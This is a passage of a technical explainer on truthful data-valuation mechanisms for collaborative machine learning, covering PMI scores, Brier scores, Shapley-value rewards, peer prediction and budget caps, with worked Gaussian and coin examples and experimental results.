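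The *Brier score* is a strictly proper alternative to the log score. The meteorologist Glenn Brier published it in 1950 as a way to check weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. If the honest probability is $p$ and the model says $q$, the expected Brier score is $p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$, which is smallest at $q = p$. The Brier score always lies between 0 and 1, whereas one confident mistake can make the log score arbitrarily bad, so an evaluator with a limited budget may prefer the Brier score.

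Averaging Brier scores over single patients checks each prediction separately, while the PMI score uses the joint probability of the whole evaluation set. In the coin example, a contributor who saw a head and a tail and one who saw nothing both predict 1/2 for every toss, so scoring tosses one at a time could not distinguish them, no matter how many tosses were scored.

Even a strictly proper rule does not ensure honest reporting if the model's forecast differs from what an honest contributor would believe. Suppose the evaluator fits the single most likely bias to the submitted tosses and applies the log score to the resulting forecast. A contributor who saw one head believes the next toss will be heads with probability 2/3. Reporting only that head gives a fitted probability of 1, so a tail would score minus infinity. The contributor would do better to report two heads and a tail, which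 gives a fitted probability of 2/3. The PMI score avoids this problem by averaging over all biases according to the posterior, which gives 2/3 from the one true toss.

### Computing the score at one parameter value

Averaging over all parameter values is easy for a coin, but for larger models it is the main practical obstacle. The direct formula is

$$p(T \mid D) = \int p(T \mid \theta)\,p(\theta \mid D)\,d\theta$$

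and $\theta$ may have hundreds of dimensions. An older formula for the same score also contains an integral over $\theta$. Chen and colleagues found a way around both. For any parameter value $\eta$ with positive probability,

$$\log\frac{p(T \mid D)}{p(T)} = \log \frac{p(\theta=\eta \mid D)\;p(\theta=\eta \mid T)}{p(\theta=\eta)\;p(\theta=\eta \mid D,T)}$$

The derivation uses only Bayes' rule and the assumption that $D$ and $T$ are independent once $\theta$ is known. By Bayes' rule,

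$$p(\eta \mid D,T) = \frac{p(D \mid \eta)\,p(T \mid \eta)\,p(\eta)}{p(D,T)}$$

Replacing $p(D \mid \eta)$ with $p(\eta \mid D)\,p(D)/p(\eta)$, doing the same for $T$, and rearranging gives the formula.

Suppose the contributor in the Gaussian example submits 1 and the evaluation point is 2. At $\eta = 0$, the density is 0.439 given the submission, 0.208 given the evaluation point, 0.399 under the prior and 0.154 given both. The product of the first two divided by the product of the last two is 1.483, and the score is its logarithm, 0.394. At $\eta = 1$, the four densities are 0.439, 0.564, 0.242 and 0.691, and the score is again 0.394.

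The evaluator therefore trains the Bayesian model three times, on the submission, on the evaluation set and on both together, and compares the posteriors at one parameter value. If the evaluator approximates the posteriors by normal distributions, it needs only their means and covariances. The 2024 paper used this method to correct an earlier Gaussian calculation by Chen, Shen and Zheng, who had concluded in 2020 that shifting the mean of the data does not change the PMI score. By their calculation, a contributor could report 10 instead of 1 without affecting the score.

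For models without such a shortcut, evaluators usually approximate the posterior by drawing samples from it. Chen and colleagues tested how long this takes on logistic regressions with two features and 40 records per dataset. They ran three to five sampling chains and stopped when the chains roughly agreed. The new formula needed about 2,600 to 3,200 steps, while the integral needed about 7,100 with three chains and more than 20,000 with four or five. In a later version of the paper, they built pairs of image datasets with known mutual information and checked whether the estimates ranked them correctly. The new formula's rankings had a correlation of about 0.97 with the true ones. Estimates of the integral from random sampling reached 0.61 on handwritten digits. On photographs they were all zero, because the probabilities were too close to zero.

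The choice of $\eta$ makes no difference when the posteriors are exact, but it can when they are approximate, because an approximation may be poor far from the centre. In the sampling test, the researchers used the most likely value of $\eta$ given both datasets.

### The 2024 simulations

Chen and colleagues also simulated contributors who edit their data to match the evaluation set. The records were points in a plane from four overlapping clusters, and a Bayesian logistic regression classified each point as belonging to the two clusters on the left or the two on the right. In two of the tests, the contributor had 20 points from each cluster, while the evaluation set had 40 points from one cluster and 20 from each of the others. To match it, the contributor copied its own points in one test and added 20 randomly generated points in the other. In the third test, the evaluation set was balanced,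 and the contributor deleted 10 of the 30 points in its largest cluster. Each figure is an average over 20,000 runs.

| Edit | PMI score before | PMI score after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy points | 2.45 | 2.42 | 80% | 85% |
| Add random points | 2.20 | 2.12 | 82% | 80% |
| Delete points | 2.14 | 1.78 | 86% | 86% |

The PMI score fell each time, as the theory predicts. Copying lowered the contributor's score by about 1%, another sign that the penalty for duplication is mild, while deleting genuine records lowered it by 17%. The case against scoring by accuracy is weaker than the researchers suggest. They write that matching the evaluation data improved accuracy, but in their results only copying did. Their later experiments on images, described above, are stronger evidence.

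In another simulation, nobody cheated. A buyer with 20 to 40 evaluation records had to pick the best one, three or five datasets from a pool of 200 to 600. The datasets differed in their mix of clusters and in how many labels were wrong. The buyer ranked them either by PMI score or by the log score of an ordinary logistic regression, then trained a classifier on its picks and tested it on 1,000 records.

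Ranking by PMI score gave a more accurate classifier on average in all 27 settings, but only by 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points, at accuracies around 77%. It did better in about 60% of the individual comparisons. Both methods reward high predicted probability, so the small advantage probably comes from the PMI score's use of the whole posterior rather than one fitted model. The gap tended to be larger with more datasets to choose from and fewer evaluation records, which make it more likely that some datasets score well by luck.

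### What the guarantee assumes

The proof assumes that the evaluator's model, given the true dataset, produces the contributor's own beliefs about the evaluation set, so the contributor and evaluator must agree on the model and the prior. If they don't, the contributor has a reason to misreport its data to correct the evaluator's predictions. Suppose the contributor in the Gaussian example thinks the prior should have been $N(0,4)$. After seeing 1, it expects the evaluation point to follow $N(0.8, 1.8)$, so it expects to gain 0.007 nats by duplicating its value and 0.030 nats by reporting 1.6 instead of 1.

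Sim and colleagues suggest that contributors agree on the model at the start using historical or public data, and choose the prior by majority vote if necessary. A vote produces a common prior for the calculation, but an outvoted contributor may still believe a different one. The agreement can also let a contributor whose measurements are noisier than the others', or differ from them by a known constant, report this to the evaluator instead of adjusting its data.

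Contributors must also believe that the evaluator drew the evaluation set from the agreed model. A contributor who suspects that many evaluation labels are wrong might withhold data or add noise to make the model less certain. Sim and colleagues propose that the evaluator remove outliers from the set. The next section covers their experiments with noisy evaluation data, which show how much error there can be before the guarantee fails.

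The submission and the evaluation set must be independent given the parameters. They are not independent if the same patient is in both. If the contributor's value of 1 were also the evaluation point, every extra copy of it would raise the contributor's score by moving the prediction closer to 1 and making it narrower.

Finally, each contributor may submit only once. The PMI score values each dataset separately, so a contributor who sends the same record under two names is paid twice. In the Gaussian example, the contributor would expect 0.163 nats instead of 0.081. False confidence from double-counting the record would not reduce this gain, because the evaluator never combines the two copies when it computes the payments.

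### Earlier payments for improvement on held-out data

The idea of paying for better predictions on unseen data is older than the PMI score. In 2015, Waggoner, Frongillo and Abernethy, in *A Market Framework for Eliciting Private Data*, described a prediction market that publishes a starting machine learning model, which participants may change one at a time. When the market closes, the operator reveals a test example and pays each participant the log probability of the outcome after their change minus the log probability before it, so a participant who made the prediction worse owes money.

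In the Gaussian example, the first participant would move the prediction from $N(0,2)$ to $N(0.5,1.5)$ and receive exactly the PMI score. If the next participant held a copy of the same record, it would have nothing to correct and would earn nothing, whereas both would receive full credit under the PMI score. When the operator adds up the payments, the scores of the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving only the difference between the final model's score and the starting model's. For a logistic regression that starts at even odds, the operator can therefore never lose more than $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, per test example.

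Participants in the market do not need to share a prior, because each one changes the prediction to match their own beliefs. But they must believe that their data are representative of the test data, and they must work out what change their data justify. For participants who just want to sell a record, Waggoner and colleagues offer a ready-made trade equal to one small step of an ordinary training algorithm. This trade has a positive expected profit if the step is small enough and the model has not already learned from that record. Waggoner and colleagues also add noise to the published predictions to hide individual trades. *Bounded-Loss Private Prediction Markets* (2017) later presented a private design that bounds the operator's losses.

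Richardson, Filos-Ratsikas and Faltings (2019), in *Rewarding High-Quality Data via Influence for Linear Regression*, pay for data rather than for changes to a model. A contributor's payment is proportional to its *influence*, which is the test loss of a model trained without the contributor's data minus the test loss of one trained with it. They calculate that if a fraction $p$ of $n$ records is honest and the rest are invented according to a wrong model, adding an invented record earns about $-2rp(1-p)/n$ and adding an honest one about $2r(1-p)^2/n$, where $r$ is the mean squared difference between the predictions of the wrong model and the right one. With 80% honest records, an invented record loses four times as much as an honest one gains. The reward for an honest record shrinks as the honest fraction grows, because fewer errors remain to correct.

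In *Budget-bounded Incentives for Federated Learning* (2020), the same researchers prove that each contributor's best strategy is either to be honest or to drop out, whatever the others do. The proof assumes that the test data is honest, that contributors' measurement errors average out to zero, and that contributors know neither the distribution of the data nor the evaluator's model. Without that knowledge, a contributor expects an invented record to have zero influence, so the evaluator can make inventing data unprofitable by subtracting a tiny amount from every payment. A real observation should reduce the loss, so a large enough payment per unit of influence makes collecting it worthwhile.

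The ignorance condition is hard to meet in federated learning, where participants train a joint model without pooling their data, because the coordinator keeps sending them the current model. But without it, a contributor may be able to gain by misreporting. Suppose the evaluator in the Gaussian example estimates the mean by averaging the submitted values and pays for low squared error. A contributor who knows the prior and has observed the value 1 expects the evaluation point to be 0.5 on average. If it is the only contributor, it can reduce the expected squared error from 1.75 to 1.5 by reporting 0.5 instead of 1. Under the PMI score it has no need to do this, because the evaluator already combines the reported value with the prior.

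## Dividing rewards by Shapley value with a hidden evaluation set

Paying each contributor its own PMI score ignores overlap between datasets. Shapley values account for the overlap, but they make each contributor's reward depend on what the others submit, and the proof for a single contributor does not cover that case.

Sim and colleagues (2026) extend the proof to Shapley values and the other semivalues. They call the result the first mechanism that provably ensures both fairness and truthfulness. Whether it is the first depends on the definition of fairness. *Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents* (Clinton et al., 2025) had already combined truthful contribution with a notion of fairness from bargaining theory, though only for estimating a mean.

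### A redundant dataset with the higher score

Sim and colleagues illustrate the problem with a synthetic regression task, where each output is a fixed function of five input features plus noise. A large contributor holds 400 records, a unique contributor holds 300 records that nobody else has, and a redundant contributor holds 250 records that are all also in the large contributor's dataset.

Scored separately, the redundant dataset gets 0.1346 and the unique one 0.1306. The order reverses when each is added to the large contributor's data, with the unique dataset bringing the score to 0.1647 and the redundant one to only 0.1469. The Shapley values are 0.049 for the unique contributor and 0.042 for the redundant one.

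These four scores fully explain the gap between the two Shapley values. Let $v(C)$ be the PMI score of the pooled data of group $C$. If one subtracts contributor $k$'s semivalue from contributor $i$'s, the groups that contain both or neither cancel, which leaves

$$\phi_i - \phi_k = \sum_{C \subseteq N \setminus \{i,k\}} \big(w_{|C|} + w_{|C|+1}\big)\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C \cup \{k\})\big]$$

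With three contributors, $C$ is either empty or contains only the large contributor, and the Shapley weights give both cases a coefficient of 1/2. The gap is therefore $\tfrac12(0.1306 - 0.1346) + \tfrac12(0.1647 - 0.1469) = 0.0069$.

The redundant contributor still receives 0.042, which comes out of the other two contributors' shares, although its records add no information to the full pool. Shapley values do not depend on who collected a record first.

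### The fairness conditions

Sim and colleagues call a set of rewards fair if it meets four conditions:

- *Uselessness:* a contributor who adds nothing to any group receives nothing.
- *Symmetry:* two contributors who add the same amount to every group receive the same reward.
- *Monotonicity:* if a contributor adds at least as much to every group as it would have under some other set of submissions, its reward is at least as high.
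- *Strict monotonicity:* if it also adds more to at least one group, its reward is strictly higher.

Every semivalue meets the first three. Strict monotonicity also requires a positive weight on every group size. Paying each contributor for its own data alone fails strict monotonicity because it puts all the weight on the empty group. In the hospital example, hospital A would get 12 under this rule whether or not hospital B had sent the same records. Leave-one-out valuation also fails because it puts all the weight on the group of all other contributors.

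### Extending the proof to groups

Suppose contributor $i$ belongs to a group whose other members together submit $X$. The evaluator pools $X$ with whatever $i$ submits and computes the PMI score of the combined data. Contributor $i$ knows neither $X$ nor the evaluation set $T$.

Imagine for a moment that it did know $X$. The argument for a single contributor would then apply with $X$ added to both sides. Sending $d'$ instead of the true dataset $d$ would lower the group's expected score by the divergence between the two predictions, $p(T \mid d, X)$ and $p(T \mid d', X)$. Since $i$ does not know $X$, it averages this loss over the values of $X$ that it considers possible:

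$$\int p(X \mid d)\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p(T \mid d, X)\,\|\,p(T \mid d', X)\big)\,dX \;\ge\; 0$$

An average of non-negative numbers is non-negative, so honest reporting gives every group that includes $i$ its highest expected score. In the Gaussian example, suppose a second contributor holds one observation. Sending the value 1 twice lowers the first contributor's score by 0.014 nats when the evaluator scores it alone, and lowers the pair's expected score by 0.011 nats.

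The argument uses $p(T \mid d, X)$ both as the evaluator's prediction from the pooled data and as what contributor $i$ would believe about the evaluation set if it saw $X$. The two agree only if $i$ thinks that the others' submissions came from the agreed model, which is the new assumption.

### From groups to semivalues

Contributor $i$'s semivalue is a weighted sum of $v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)$ over groups $C$ of other contributors. Contributor $i$ cannot change $v(C)$, because it uses none of $i$'s data. For every group $C$, the expected value of $v(C \cup \{i\})$ is highest when $i$ is honest. Because the weights are non-negative, honesty also maximises $i$'s expected semivalue. In the Gaussian example with two contributors, the first expects a Shapley value of 0.060 nats if it is honest and 0.047 if it sends its value twice.

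Calculating Shapley values exactly requires scoring every possible group of contributors. Three contributors form eight groups, counting the empty one, and scoring them took Sim and colleagues about an hour for a small neural network. Twenty contributors form more than a million groups. The evaluator can instead estimate the values from a random sample of groups. If the estimates are right on average, the expected rewards do not change and the proof still holds.

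### Why the result is an equilibrium

Because of this assumption, the extended proof establishes only an equilibrium. It does not show that honesty is best whatever the others do.

Suppose the contributor who holds the value 1 suspects that its peer adds 2 to its own measurement before submitting. If the contributor reports a single value $r$, its expected loss is $(r-1)^2/12$ nats when the evaluator scores it alone and $(r+1)^2/24$ when the evaluator scores the pair. Reporting −1 would cancel the peer's lie and give the pair its best prediction. The Shapley value weights both cases equally, so the contributor's best report is 1/3. A reader might want a well-informed hospital to adjust its data this way to correct the joint model, but the evaluator no longer receives the actual measurement.

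Sim and colleagues argue that contributors will settle on the honest equilibrium anyway. Shapley values add up to the full pool's score, whose expected value is highest when everyone is honest, so no other equilibrium gives a larger expected total. They conclude that all contributors will prefer honesty, but this doesn't follow, because a larger total can still leave one contributor with a smaller reward.

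The Gaussian example gives a better reason for optimism, at least about lies that shift a value by a constant. Under Shapley values, the best response to a peer who adds $b$ is to subtract $b/3$, and the peer's best response is then to add $b/9$. Each response is a third the size of the last, so honesty is the only equilibrium. Under leave-one-out, the best response to $b$ is to subtract $b$, so any two lies that cancel are an equilibrium, and the evaluator gets the right joint model from two false records.

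### How much weight to put on small groups

The evaluator can make contributors less dependent on each other's honesty by giving small groups more weight. Kwon and Zou's *Beta Shapley* (2021) introduced a family of semivalues that does this to measure the effect of a single record more reliably. Two numbers control the weights. With three contributors, the Shapley value puts 33% of the weight on a contributor's own data alone, Beta(4,1) puts 67%, and Beta(16,1) puts 89%.

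The table applies these weights to the two examples above. The middle column shows what the contributor who holds the value 1 should report when its peer adds 2. The last column shows how much more the unique contributor receives than the redundant one.

| Rule | Best report (honest: 1) | Unique minus redundant |
|---|---|---|
| Own data alone | 1 | −0.0040 |
| Beta(16,1) | 0.94 | −0.0027 |
| Beta(4,1) | 0.78 | +0.0004 |
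| Shapley value | 0.33 | +0.0069 |
| Leave-one-out | −1 | +0.0178 |

Beta(16,1) removes nearly all of the incentive to correct the peer, but it still pays the redundant contributor more. It meets all four fairness conditions because every weight is positive, so meeting them guarantees very little about how strongly the rewards respond to overlap.

Sim and colleagues saw the same trade-off in an experiment where one contributor added errors to its data. As they put more weight on small groups, that contributor had less influence on the others' rewards. An honest contributor would clearly have lost by adding false records if it were rewarded for its own data alone, but the loss was less clear under Shapley values.

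Putting weight on small groups also makes valuations more sensitive to the evaluator's choices, which strongly affect models trained on little data. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) changed how the valuation handles very small groups and found that Shapley rankings shifted considerably. Banzhaf rankings, which put less weight on such groups, were much more stable.

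### Rankings

Some evaluators want only the ranking, for example because they will buy data from the highest-ranked contributors. The formula for the gap between two semivalues covers this case too. A lie by contributor $i$ lowers the expected value of each $v(C \cup \{i\})$ and doesn't change any $v(C \cup \{k\})$. Contributor $i$ therefore can't expect to raise its semivalue relative to a rival's by lying, even if the lie also lowers the rival's semivalue.

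Sim and colleagues infer that lying can't improve a contributor's rank, but their proof is about the expected gap, not the probability of finishing ahead. Suppose two contributors in the Gaussian example hold the same record, with value 1. If both are honest, they tie. If one sends the record twice, the gap between their Shapley values is the difference between their own PMI scores. By the earlier calculation, the duplicator finishes ahead on about 61% of draws, so a contributor who cares only about its rank would duplicate.

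### Experiments with honest peers

Sim and colleagues tested the method on four combinations of data and model:

| Data | Bayesian model | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic regression task | Gaussian process | 1,000 from contributors |
| Heart disease | Logistic regression | 990, of which 30% for evaluation |
| Power plant output | Neural network, one hidden layer | 9,568, of which 25% for evaluation |
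| Blood cell images, eight cell types | Multinomial logistic regression | 10,927 from contributors, 3,007 for evaluation |

Three contributors shared the data in each case. Two were honest, and the third tried six strategies: sending its true dataset, sending half of it, putting errors in the labels or outputs (in 5% of records for the classification tasks), sending three copies, adding 10% false records from outside its own range of inputs, and adding noise to the input features.

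On the first three datasets, the contributor's average score was highest when it was honest, whether its data was scored alone or by Shapley value. The size of the evaluation set did not change this, though scores varied less with larger sets. When the contributor withheld half of its data or corrupted its labels, the honest peers' Shapley values rose because their data then mattered more.

The researchers also ran the synthetic task with 20 contributors and the blood-cell task with six. For the 20-contributor run, they estimated the Shapley values from 3,000 samples. The table shows the average Shapley value of the contributor that varied its strategy, with standard deviations.

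| Submission | 20 contributors, synthetic data | 6 contributors, blood cells |
|---|---|---|
| True dataset | 0.01608 ± 0.00266 | 1.15996 ± 0.00843 |
| Half of the records | 0.01099 ± 0.00208 | 1.11632 ± 0.00815 |
| Errors in labels or outputs | 0.01137 ± 0.00322 | 1.12150 ± 0.00848 |
| Three copies | 0.01605 ± 0.00611 | 1.16659 ± 0.00909 |
| False records added | −0.00578 ± 0.01563 | 1.14006 ± 0.00863 |
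| Noisy inputs | 0.00620 ± 0.00395 | 1.15340 ± 0.00851 |

With 20 contributors, withholding half of the records reduced the reward by about a third, and adding false records made it negative on average. Sending three copies earned practically the same reward as honesty. The difference of 0.00003 is tiny compared with the spread over 20 runs, so the experiment can't show that duplication reduces the reward. But duplication more than doubled the standard deviation, which would deter a risk-averse contributor.

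### When duplication pays

On the blood cell dataset, sending three copies earned about 0.6% more than honesty. The paper's caption for these numbers wrongly lists honesty as the best strategy, but its text correctly states that duplication wins on this dataset. Duplication also won with three contributors, and when the evaluator scored the contributor alone.

The theorem is about what a contributor expects if the agreed model is right, so this result doesn't contradict it. Sim and colleagues attribute the result to an uncertain prior. The images are fairly easy to classify, so a model with a very uncertain prior gives the right cell type too little probability. Extra copies make its predictions more confident, and that confidence turns out to be justified.

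The other contributors' rewards support this explanation. When one contributor duplicated its data, its reward rose by 0.0066, while the other five contributors' rewards fell by a total of 0.0070. The sum of all six rewards, which equals the score of the full pool, hardly changed. The copies evidently raised the contributor's score in small groups, where the prior still matters, without improving the joint model, so its extra reward came out of the other contributors' shares.

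Researchers had already seen the same effect in Bayesian neural networks. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) sharpened the posterior of an image classifier as if each training record had occurred many times. Predictions on held-out photographs improved significantly once the sharpening corresponded to more than ten copies of each record. Their method also strengthens the prior, which a contributor can't do by duplicating data.

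The cause is still unsettled. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) links the effect strongly to the prior, but also produces it in other ways and suggests that it probably has no single explanation. Sim and colleagues report testing a more informative prior only on the synthetic task, so their explanation of the blood-cell result is plausible but untested.

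### When withholding pays

Noise in the evaluation set has the opposite effect. If the evaluation labels contain errors that the model does not allow for, even an honest submission can lead to an overconfident prediction. In the Gaussian example, the agreed model gives the evaluation point a noise variance of 1. If the contributor knows that the variance is really about 2, its expected score for an honest submission is zero, the same as for sending nothing. With any more noise, it does better by withholding its data.

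Sim and colleagues found this pattern when they added noise to the evaluation outputs. Sending honest data scored best while the noise was low. At higher noise levels, sending half of the records scored better on the synthetic task, and sending wrong labels or noisy outputs scored better on the other three. Each of these strategies makes the model less certain. Sim and colleagues also generated evaluation data from a modified version of the synthetic formula. Small modifications did no harm, but large ones let the contributor gain by withholding records or adding false ones.

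Changing only which inputs appeared in the evaluation set did not make lying score higher than honesty, except on the blood cell data, where duplicating data already scored higher. This is an advantage over accuracy, which a contributor could raise by matching the mix of inputs in the test data. A contributor also couldn't gain by misstating how noisy its measurements were, because its score fell as its stated noise level moved further from the true one.

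One formula covers both duplication and withholding. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, describes a generalised posterior,

$$p_w(\theta \mid D) \propto p(\theta)\,p(D \mid \theta)^w$$

in which the weight $w$ controls how strongly the data move the prior. A weight above 1 concentrates the posterior and a weight below 1 spreads it out. A contributor who sends $k$ copies sets $w = k$ for its own records, and one who sends a random half does something close to setting $w = \tfrac12$. If the model is right, 1 is the best weight. If the model is wrong, some other weight may predict the evaluation set better, and the contributor has a reason to choose it.

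*A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020) shows the best weight moving this way. Sharpening the posterior improved predictions when the labels were clean. As the researchers added label noise, the benefit disappeared, and then sharpening made predictions worse.

An evaluator could choose $w$ using public data before contributors submit anything. This would remove much of the reason to duplicate or withhold data, although a single weight can't correct every kind of error. Jewson points out that collecting more data generally doesn't help, because the mismatch between model and data remains.

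Sim and colleagues expect misspecification to be minor in practice, partly because the parties can revise a model that predicts badly. The blood-cell result counts against this, because a standard model with a standard prior was wrong enough to reward duplication even though nobody had added noise or changed the evaluation set.

### A peer with bad data

Duplicating data can also raise a contributor's reward when a peer's data is inaccurate. The evaluator gives the peer's records as much weight as anyone else's, so a contributor who knows they are bad can send extra copies of its own data to outweigh them. In the Gaussian example with two contributors, duplication raises a contributor's expected Shapley value once the peer's noise variance exceeds about 2.5, where the agreed model assumes a variance of 1. If the evaluator rewarded each contributor for its own data alone, the peer's noise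 would make no difference.

In the experiments, honesty usually remained the best strategy when a peer corrupted part of its data. Duplicating data could be a better strategy at higher error rates, when the peer had wrong outputs in 10% of its records on the synthetic task or wrong labels on 6% of its blood cells. These rates are not extreme for medical labels, and a hospital that has worked with a careless partner may well suspect that the partner's data has this many errors.

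### Limited budgets

The PMI score has no upper limit, so rewards based on it could exceed the evaluator's limited budget. Dividing every Shapley value by a constant chosen in advance is harmless because it reduces the expected rewards for honest and dishonest submissions by the same factor. The constant might still be too small for an unusually high score, so Sim and colleagues add a cap.

A contributor whose reward has reached the cap gains nothing from better data. With a cap of 0.06 on the synthetic task, a contributor who sent three copies received the same maximum reward as an honest one. Sim and colleagues conclude that a capped reward is still truthful, but not strictly truthful.

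That is too generous when the cap applies on some draws of the evaluation set and not on others. Suppose the evaluator in the Gaussian example pays the contributor's own PMI score up to a cap of 0.2 nats. An honest contributor scores as much as 0.394 on lucky draws but loses everything above 0.2, and it still takes the full loss on bad draws, so its expected reward falls from 0.081 to 0.018. If it reports 0.5 instead of 1, its score never exceeds 0.206, so the cap removes almost nothing and its expected reward is 0.060, more than three times what it gets for reporting honestly.

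A guaranteed minimum causes the reverse problem, because if no reward can fall below zero, someone without any data can send random records and hope they earn a positive reward by chance. Sim and colleagues mention this as a conflict with the usual promise that nobody loses by taking part.

Another way to stay within budget is to divide every Shapley value by the largest one, so that the top contributor receives the full budget $B$ and everyone else receives a fraction of it. The proof then fails because the divisor depends on the submissions. Honesty maximises the expected value of $\phi_i$, but it may not maximise the expected value of the ratio that now determines the contributor's reward.

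Suppose two evaluation sets are equally likely, and a rival's Shapley value is 1 on the first and 10 on the second. An honest contributor has a value of 4 on both, so it receives all of $B$ with the first set and 40% with the second, an average of 70%. If a lie changed its values to 1 and 5, its average value would fall from 4 to 3, but it would receive 100% and 50% of $B$, an average of 75%.

Sim and colleagues do prove a weaker result. Honesty maximises the ratio of the contributor's expected value to the expected largest value, because a lie lowers the numerator by at least as much as the denominator. If necessary, a constant is added to the denominator. In the example, lying reduces this ratio from 0.57 to 0.55. But contributors receive the average of the individual ratios rather than this ratio of averages.

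The group proof works for any strictly proper scoring rule, so an evaluator can use the Brier score to avoid both the cap and the variable divisor. Sim and colleagues define the Brier score as a sum of squared differences over all classes, which ranges from 0 to 2. No contributor can change a group's average score by more than 2, so the evaluator can choose in advance a constant divisor that keeps every reward within the budget.

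## Using other contributors' data as the evaluation set

An evaluator may have no data of its own, for example because privacy rules keep it from collecting patient records. It can instead evaluate each contributor's data using the other contributors' submissions. The truthfulness proofs require only that the contributor hasn't seen the evaluation data and that those data depend on the same parameters as the contributor's.

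The idea comes from *peer prediction*, a family of methods for getting honest reports when nobody can check them against the truth. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced it in 2005. The organiser rewards each participant for how well their report predicts, or agrees with, the others' reports.

### Predicting the others' data

The 2020 paper by Chen and colleagues applies peer prediction to datasets. Let $D_{-i}$ be the pooled submissions of everyone except contributor $i$. The contributor's score is

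$$s_i = \log\frac{p(D_{-i} \mid D_i)}{p(D_{-i})} = \log \int \frac{p(\theta \mid D_i)\,p(\theta \mid D_{-i})}{p(\theta)}\,d\theta$$

This is the PMI score with $D_{-i}$ in place of the evaluation set. If the other contributors are honest, lying lowers a contributor's expected score by the same amount as before.

Scores can be negative, and the evaluator has a fixed budget $B$ for $n$ contributors. It therefore works out the lowest and highest possible scores, $L$ and $R$, and pays

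$$r_i = \frac{B}{n}\cdot\frac{s_i - L}{R - L}$$

Every payment then lies between 0 and $B/n$. Because $L$ and $R$ don't depend on what anyone submits, honesty remains the best response to honest peers.

Suppose a coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, with both equally likely, and two contributors have each seen one toss. The evaluator has 100 dollars to pay them. If the two reports match, each contributor gets the highest score, $\log 1.36$, and 50 dollars. If they differ, each gets the lowest score, $\log 0.64$, and nothing. Two honest reports match 68% of the time, so an honest contributor expects 34 dollars.

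A contributor who has seen no toss and invents one earns 25 dollars on average, which is most of what an honest contributor expects. If the evaluator accepts empty submissions, submitting nothing pays 29.60 dollars, because a score of zero is well above the minimum. Chen and colleagues warn about such fake submissions at the end of their paper, and add that opening several accounts would make them even more profitable.

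The budget guarantee also requires that $L$ and $R$ exist, which they do when the parameter has finitely many possible values. For a Gaussian mean, the 2020 paper concludes that limiting the number of records is enough, but this relies on the faulty calculation in which shifting the data left the score unchanged. In the Gaussian example, two contributors each score 16.8 nats if both report 10, and −49.9 nats if one reports 10 and the other −10. Scores can grow without limit in either direction as the reported values get larger in magnitude, so the evaluator would also have to restrict the range of values it accepts.

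### When honesty is strictly better

As with a held-out evaluation set, the others' data must be extensive enough to reveal a lie. For parameters with finitely many values, Chen and colleagues use a matrix of the posterior probabilities $p(\theta \mid D_{-i})$, with one row for each dataset the others might hold and one column for each parameter value. Honesty is strictly better than any report with a different posterior if the rank of this matrix equals the number of parameter values.

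That matrix can be enormous, so they also give a condition that is easy to check. If different parameter values always produce different data distributions, the other contributors need at least as many records in total as there are parameter values, minus one.

For example, if the coin could also be fair, the other contributors would need two tosses between them, as the evaluation set did in the earlier coin example. Real datasets usually have far more than two records.

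### Collecting data repeatedly

Chen and colleagues propose a different rule for an evaluator who collects data every day. Each day's parameters are drawn independently from the same prior. The evaluator pays for Monday's data on Tuesday, after comparing a contributor's Monday data with other contributors' data from both days. Honest Monday data should be related to the others' Monday data but not to their Tuesday data.

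Let $K$ be the ratio inside the logarithm of $s_i$, calculated once with the others' Monday data and once with their Tuesday data. The score is

$$s_i = f'\!\left(\frac{1}{K_{\text{Tue}}}\right) - f^*\!\left(f'\!\left(\frac{1}{K_{\text{Mon}}}\right)\right)$$

where $f$ is a convex function and $f^*(y) = \sup_x\,(xy - f(x))$ is its convex conjugate. With $f(x) = \log(1+e^x)$, one of the choices they suggest, the score always lies between 0.5 and 1.69. It rises with $K_{\text{Mon}}$ and falls with $K_{\text{Tue}}$. The evaluator can therefore stay within its budget for any data distribution, including the Gaussian. On the last day there are no later data to compare with, so it uses the one-time rule or pays everyone the same amount.

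The universal bounds weaken the incentive to report real tosses. In the coin example, with 100 dollars a day, an honest contributor expects 34.66 dollars and one who invents a toss expects 33.39. The difference is 1.27 dollars, compared with 9 dollars under the one-time rule, so a contributor who must pay 2 dollars to look at a toss will invent one instead.

### Two contributors always earn the same

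With only two contributors, Sim and colleagues point out that both receive the same reward under the one-time rule, whatever they submit:

$$\log\frac{p(D_2 \mid D_1)}{p(D_2)} = \log\frac{p(D_1, D_2)}{p(D_1)\,p(D_2)} = \log\frac{p(D_1 \mid D_2)}{p(D_1)}$$

The large and small datasets each improve on the prior's prediction of the other by exactly the same amount. In the Gaussian example, if one contributor has nine observations and the other has one, both expect 0.299 nats.

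Adding a third contributor breaks the tie, but rewards still aren't close to proportional to the number of observations each contributor has. If the third also has one observation, the contributor with nine expects a reward of 0.458 nats and the other two expect 0.303 each. The gap is small because the contributor with nine has only two observations to predict, while each of the others has ten.

Sim and colleagues contrast this with Shapley values on their synthetic regression task, where a contributor with 400 records gets 0.098 and one with 300 gets 0.066. These add up to 0.164, which matches the score of the two contributors' pooled data on the held-out set in the earlier example. The Shapley values therefore seem to have been computed with an evaluation set, which the evaluator doesn't have here.

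### Taking an evaluation set from each contributor

For an evaluator without its own data, Sim and colleagues combine peer data with Shapley values. The procedure has four steps:

1. Randomly split each contributor's submission into an evaluation part and a remaining part.
2. For each contributor $j$, use its evaluation part $T_j$ to score the remaining data of every possible group.
3. Compute everyone's Shapley values from those scores, which gives one set of Shapley values for each $T_j$.
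4. Pay contributor $i$ the sum of its Shapley values over all the evaluation parts except its own.

Contributors now share most of the same evaluation data, and their rewards depend on how the data are divided among the others. This restores most of the fairness conditions. But two contributors who add the same amount to every group can still receive different rewards, because each is left out of a different calculation.

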